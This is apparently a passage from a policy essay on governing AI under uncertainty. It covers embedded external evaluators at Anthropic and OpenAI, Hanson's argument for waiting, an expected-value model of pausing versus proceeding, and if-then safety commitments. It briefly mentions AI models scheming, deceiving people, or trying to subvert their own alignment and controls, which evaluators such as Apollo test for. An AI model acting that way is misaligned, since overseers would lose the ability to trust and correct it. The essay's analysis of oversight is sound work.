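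Internal inspection has the same asymmetry as testing, since finding a plan to deceive people would be much stronger evidence than finding none. To learn how far to trust a clean result, researchers can plant known faults in models and see how many their colleagues find.

### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies hold much of the best evidence about current models. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment staff. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations.

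Anthropic set out four conditions for judging the most advanced models from outside, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Evaluators need expertise, independence from the company, enough access, and the freedom to publish. The two companies' terms differ most on the last three.

The terms for METR in this table come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Infobae. Those for Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, come mostly from its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from the agreement as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

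| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls |
| Size | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Laptops, office space and internal tools | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | As with a colleague, except on restricted subjects | Pre-approved staff; for others, Apollo must first involve OpenAI |
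| Publication | No veto, but narrow redactions that METR may dispute in public | Redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Findings from conversations | No special rule reported | Only if OpenAI confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently |

Anthropic also withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models from METR. It gives its other evaluators less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

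OpenAI's remaining agreements are narrower still. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment of how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that this work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes Goodfire more like a contractor than an auditor.

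Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said evaluators learn from employees what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz, who also writes as thezvi, welcomed the agreements and called the partners credible, but thought the agreements plainly fell short of Altman's promise.

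The criticism is fair, though even limited terms can be valuable. Apollo may state publicly which questions it couldn't assess and when OpenAI declined to confirm something, so readers can tell whether Apollo looked and found nothing or wasn't able to look.

Making evaluators independent is the harder problem. Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, while a bank can't choose its examiners or end their visit. Anthropic also kept secret, for commercial reasons, most of the material behind METR's finding that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, according to *Anthropic отложила обучение своей следующей ИИ-модели* (2026). Other researchers therefore can't fully check METR's judgement, though it is still much better evidence than the company's own would have been.

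Evaluators inside a company can learn a lot about what its models can do and tend to do, but they will learn much less about what happens in hospitals, schools or elections, where other people decide how to use the models.

### The case for waiting

Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence dilemma that governments face in the meantime. Rules imposed early may turn out to be useless or harmful, but if governments wait for strong evidence, it may arrive after the damage.

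Robin Hanson made one of the best arguments for waiting in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He agreed that AI would eventually deserve a lot of attention, but argued that people would know more later and could save their money until then. He also thought that serious problems usually become apparent before it is too late, and that people anticipate them better when they have concrete designs to study. He compared early work on AI risk to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction.

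Hanson's argument depends heavily on how long the wait is. If savings grow by 5% a year, a fund for AI safety would be about 130 times as large after a century, which is a strong reason to save, but only about 1.6 times as large after ten years. Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away and perhaps several. That estimate now looks far too long, at least for the kinds of mental work in which AI already outperforms experts.

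He allowed an exception for AI that arrived in one sudden jump. People could influence it only beforehand, and since nobody could foresee the date, they would have to start early. Even if the average wait were two centuries, a jump that was equally likely in any year would have a 0.5% chance of coming next year, which he accepted was enough to justify doing something. But he thought such a jump unlikely, because most innovation consists of many small improvements. The best locomotives, for example, improved fairly smoothly over time.

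The evidence since then is mixed. AI has advanced through a long series of models, much as Hanson expected, and people saw concrete problems before any catastrophe. But the breakthrough in mathematics and the success on AISI's hardest network both came with little warning, so a series of small improvements can still produce an ability rather suddenly.

Hanson wanted people to hold back until the problems had appeared "in a substantial form", with real designs to study. The intrusions of July 2026 are concrete problems in existing systems, so by his standard much of the waiting is over. Someone can accept his reasoning from 2019 and conclude that now is the time to spend the money.

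### What waiting is worth

An invented example shows what the decision depends on. Suppose that AI is equally likely to be a benefit worth +100 and a threat worth −200, and that stopping is worth 0. If people go ahead without trying to learn which it is, the expected value is

$$0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times (-200) = -50$$

Stopping is better than that. But suppose they go ahead while studying the question, and stop if they confirm the threat. Let $q$ be the chance that, in the threat case, the harm comes before the answer. If the answer comes first, they stop in time and lose nothing, so the expected value is

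$$0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times \bigl(q \times (-200) + (1-q) \times 0\bigr) = 50 - 100q$$

| Chance that harm comes first ($q$) | Go ahead while learning | Stop now | Go ahead blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +50 | 0 | −50 |
| 0.25 | +25 | 0 | −50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −50 |
| 0.75 | −25 | 0 | −50 |
| 1 | −50 | 0 | −50 |

Going ahead while learning is better than stopping only if $q$ is below one half. The person in this example has no leaning about AI's direction, yet the three options differ greatly in value. That person most needs to find out whether the harm would come slowly enough for anyone to notice and respond.

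Step 3 of the argument from ignorance, that one should not judge a matter without knowing the facts it depends on, is therefore reasonable advice about belief but poor advice about action. People can choose well among these options without deciding whether AI is a threat, though they still need some idea of $q$ and the stakes.

The odds matter too. If the chance of threat is $p$ instead of one half, going ahead while learning is worth $100(1-p) - 200pq$, which is above zero when

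$$q < \frac{1-p}{2p}$$

Going ahead while learning is better than stopping if $q$ is below 0.75 when $p = 0.4$, or below about 0.06 when $p = 0.9$. If $p$ is less than one third, going ahead is better even if the answer always comes too late. Someone whose credence in threat ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 therefore gets a clear verdict only if $q$ is very small. That is a good reason to reduce $q$, for example by improving tests and slowing the most dangerous work.

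People could also pause, learn the answer, and continue only if it is good. If the delay reduces the value by $d$ on average, pausing is worth $50 - d$, which is better than going ahead while learning when $d$ is less than $100q$. With $q = 0.25$, pausing is better when $d$ is below 25. But this works only if people can find the answer during the pause, and some evidence comes only from building more capable models or watching people use them.

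The example also assumes that people stop once they have confirmed the threat. In reality a company might dispute the evidence, or fear that a rival would carry on. Let $s$ be the chance that they do stop in time after a confirmed warning. The expected value is then

$$50 - 100\bigl(1-(1-q)s\bigr)$$

With $q = 0.25$ and $s = 1$, this is the +25 in the table. Because a plan to watch and wait depends on the ability to stop, the value falls to −12.5 if $s$ is one half, and stopping now would be better.

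### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is meant to raise $s$ by settling the response in advance. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model without stronger safeguards if tests show that it could help a novice make a biological weapon. People who disagree about AI's direction can support the same promise, since optimists expect it to restrict developers only rarely and pessimists want the release held back whenever the tests show that danger.

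Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and other leading companies followed. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic, which sorted models into safety levels, had promised to define level 4, including the tests that would warn of it, by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude 4 Opus under level 3 protections without having published those tests. The company replied that it had revised the policy in 2024 and that the current version included general thresholds for level 4.

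Revising a policy as people learn more is reasonable, since thresholds set in 2023 could easily be wrong. But a company that can rewrite its promise just before the condition applies is barely bound by it. Nathan Calvin, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, charges that the third version of the policy goes further and abandons Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risks are acceptable.

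Dario Amodei argued on November 30, 2026 that only a law could make every company comply. He proposed requiring companies to halt the training or use of models above certain capability thresholds if the safeguards aren't ready. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that regulators could also block releases and even internal use, and that licensed outsiders would carry out mandatory tests. Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to speed up work on its successors.

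Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay is a real sacrifice because leading US companies in the industry are often only a few months apart. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei says the company will extend the delay if its security isn't good enough by January.

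Andrew Yoon of the organisation CivAI considers both the 14 days and the proposed law too weak to prevent a sharp acceleration. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI also points out that Anthropic had earlier lobbied against broad preventive rules, as *Anthropic отложила обучение своей следующей ИИ-модели* reports. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders can't verify the delay, because they never saw the original schedule and Anthropic alone decides when the work is ready. Embedded evaluators could answer this objection if the company let them publish the dates.

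The most serious weakness of an if-then commitment is that it relies on a test to reveal the dangerous ability, so a company with a poor test may act too late. The company could instead require good evidence that the ability is absent, but such evidence is hard to get, so a strict version of that rule might block harmless models. How strict the rule should be depends on the possible harm. Blocking several harmless models could be justified to avoid releasing one that might help somebody start a pandemic, but plainly not to avoid releasing one that might write poor marketing emails.

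### Measures that help either way

Some measures are worth taking however AI turns out. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems. These fixes make it harder for criminals to steal a model, which matters if AI is dangerous, and they protect a valuable product and its customers if AI is mostly beneficial. The hospital defences and DNA screening that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend are also worthwhile in either case.

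Such measures are easy to agree on, but they may not be enough. Amodei thinks people can make AI's risks very small with the right choices. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but that Anthropic's standards are still far too low for superintelligence. If he is right, a government could take every uncontroversial precaution and still be unprepared for superintelligence, the most important case.

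Precautions also use up money and trust. Hanson worried that if people sounded the alarm too early, the public would learn to dismiss such warnings as scaremongering, including a later one that was justified. This is a reason to favor precautions whose benefits people can see even if no catastrophe comes, and to describe uncertain dangers as uncertain.

Even then, somebody has to decide which harms matter most and how much benefit to give up to avoid them. Cremer and Whittlestone want warning signs to prompt technical work and also public debate, through methods such as citizens' juries, in which ordinary people hear from experts and then deliberate. They note that non-experts often pick up the subject quickly and know things about using a technology that its developers don't. A jury can help decide what risk of a model-designed virus people would accept in return for faster medical research,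 though it can't determine whether a model is able to design one.
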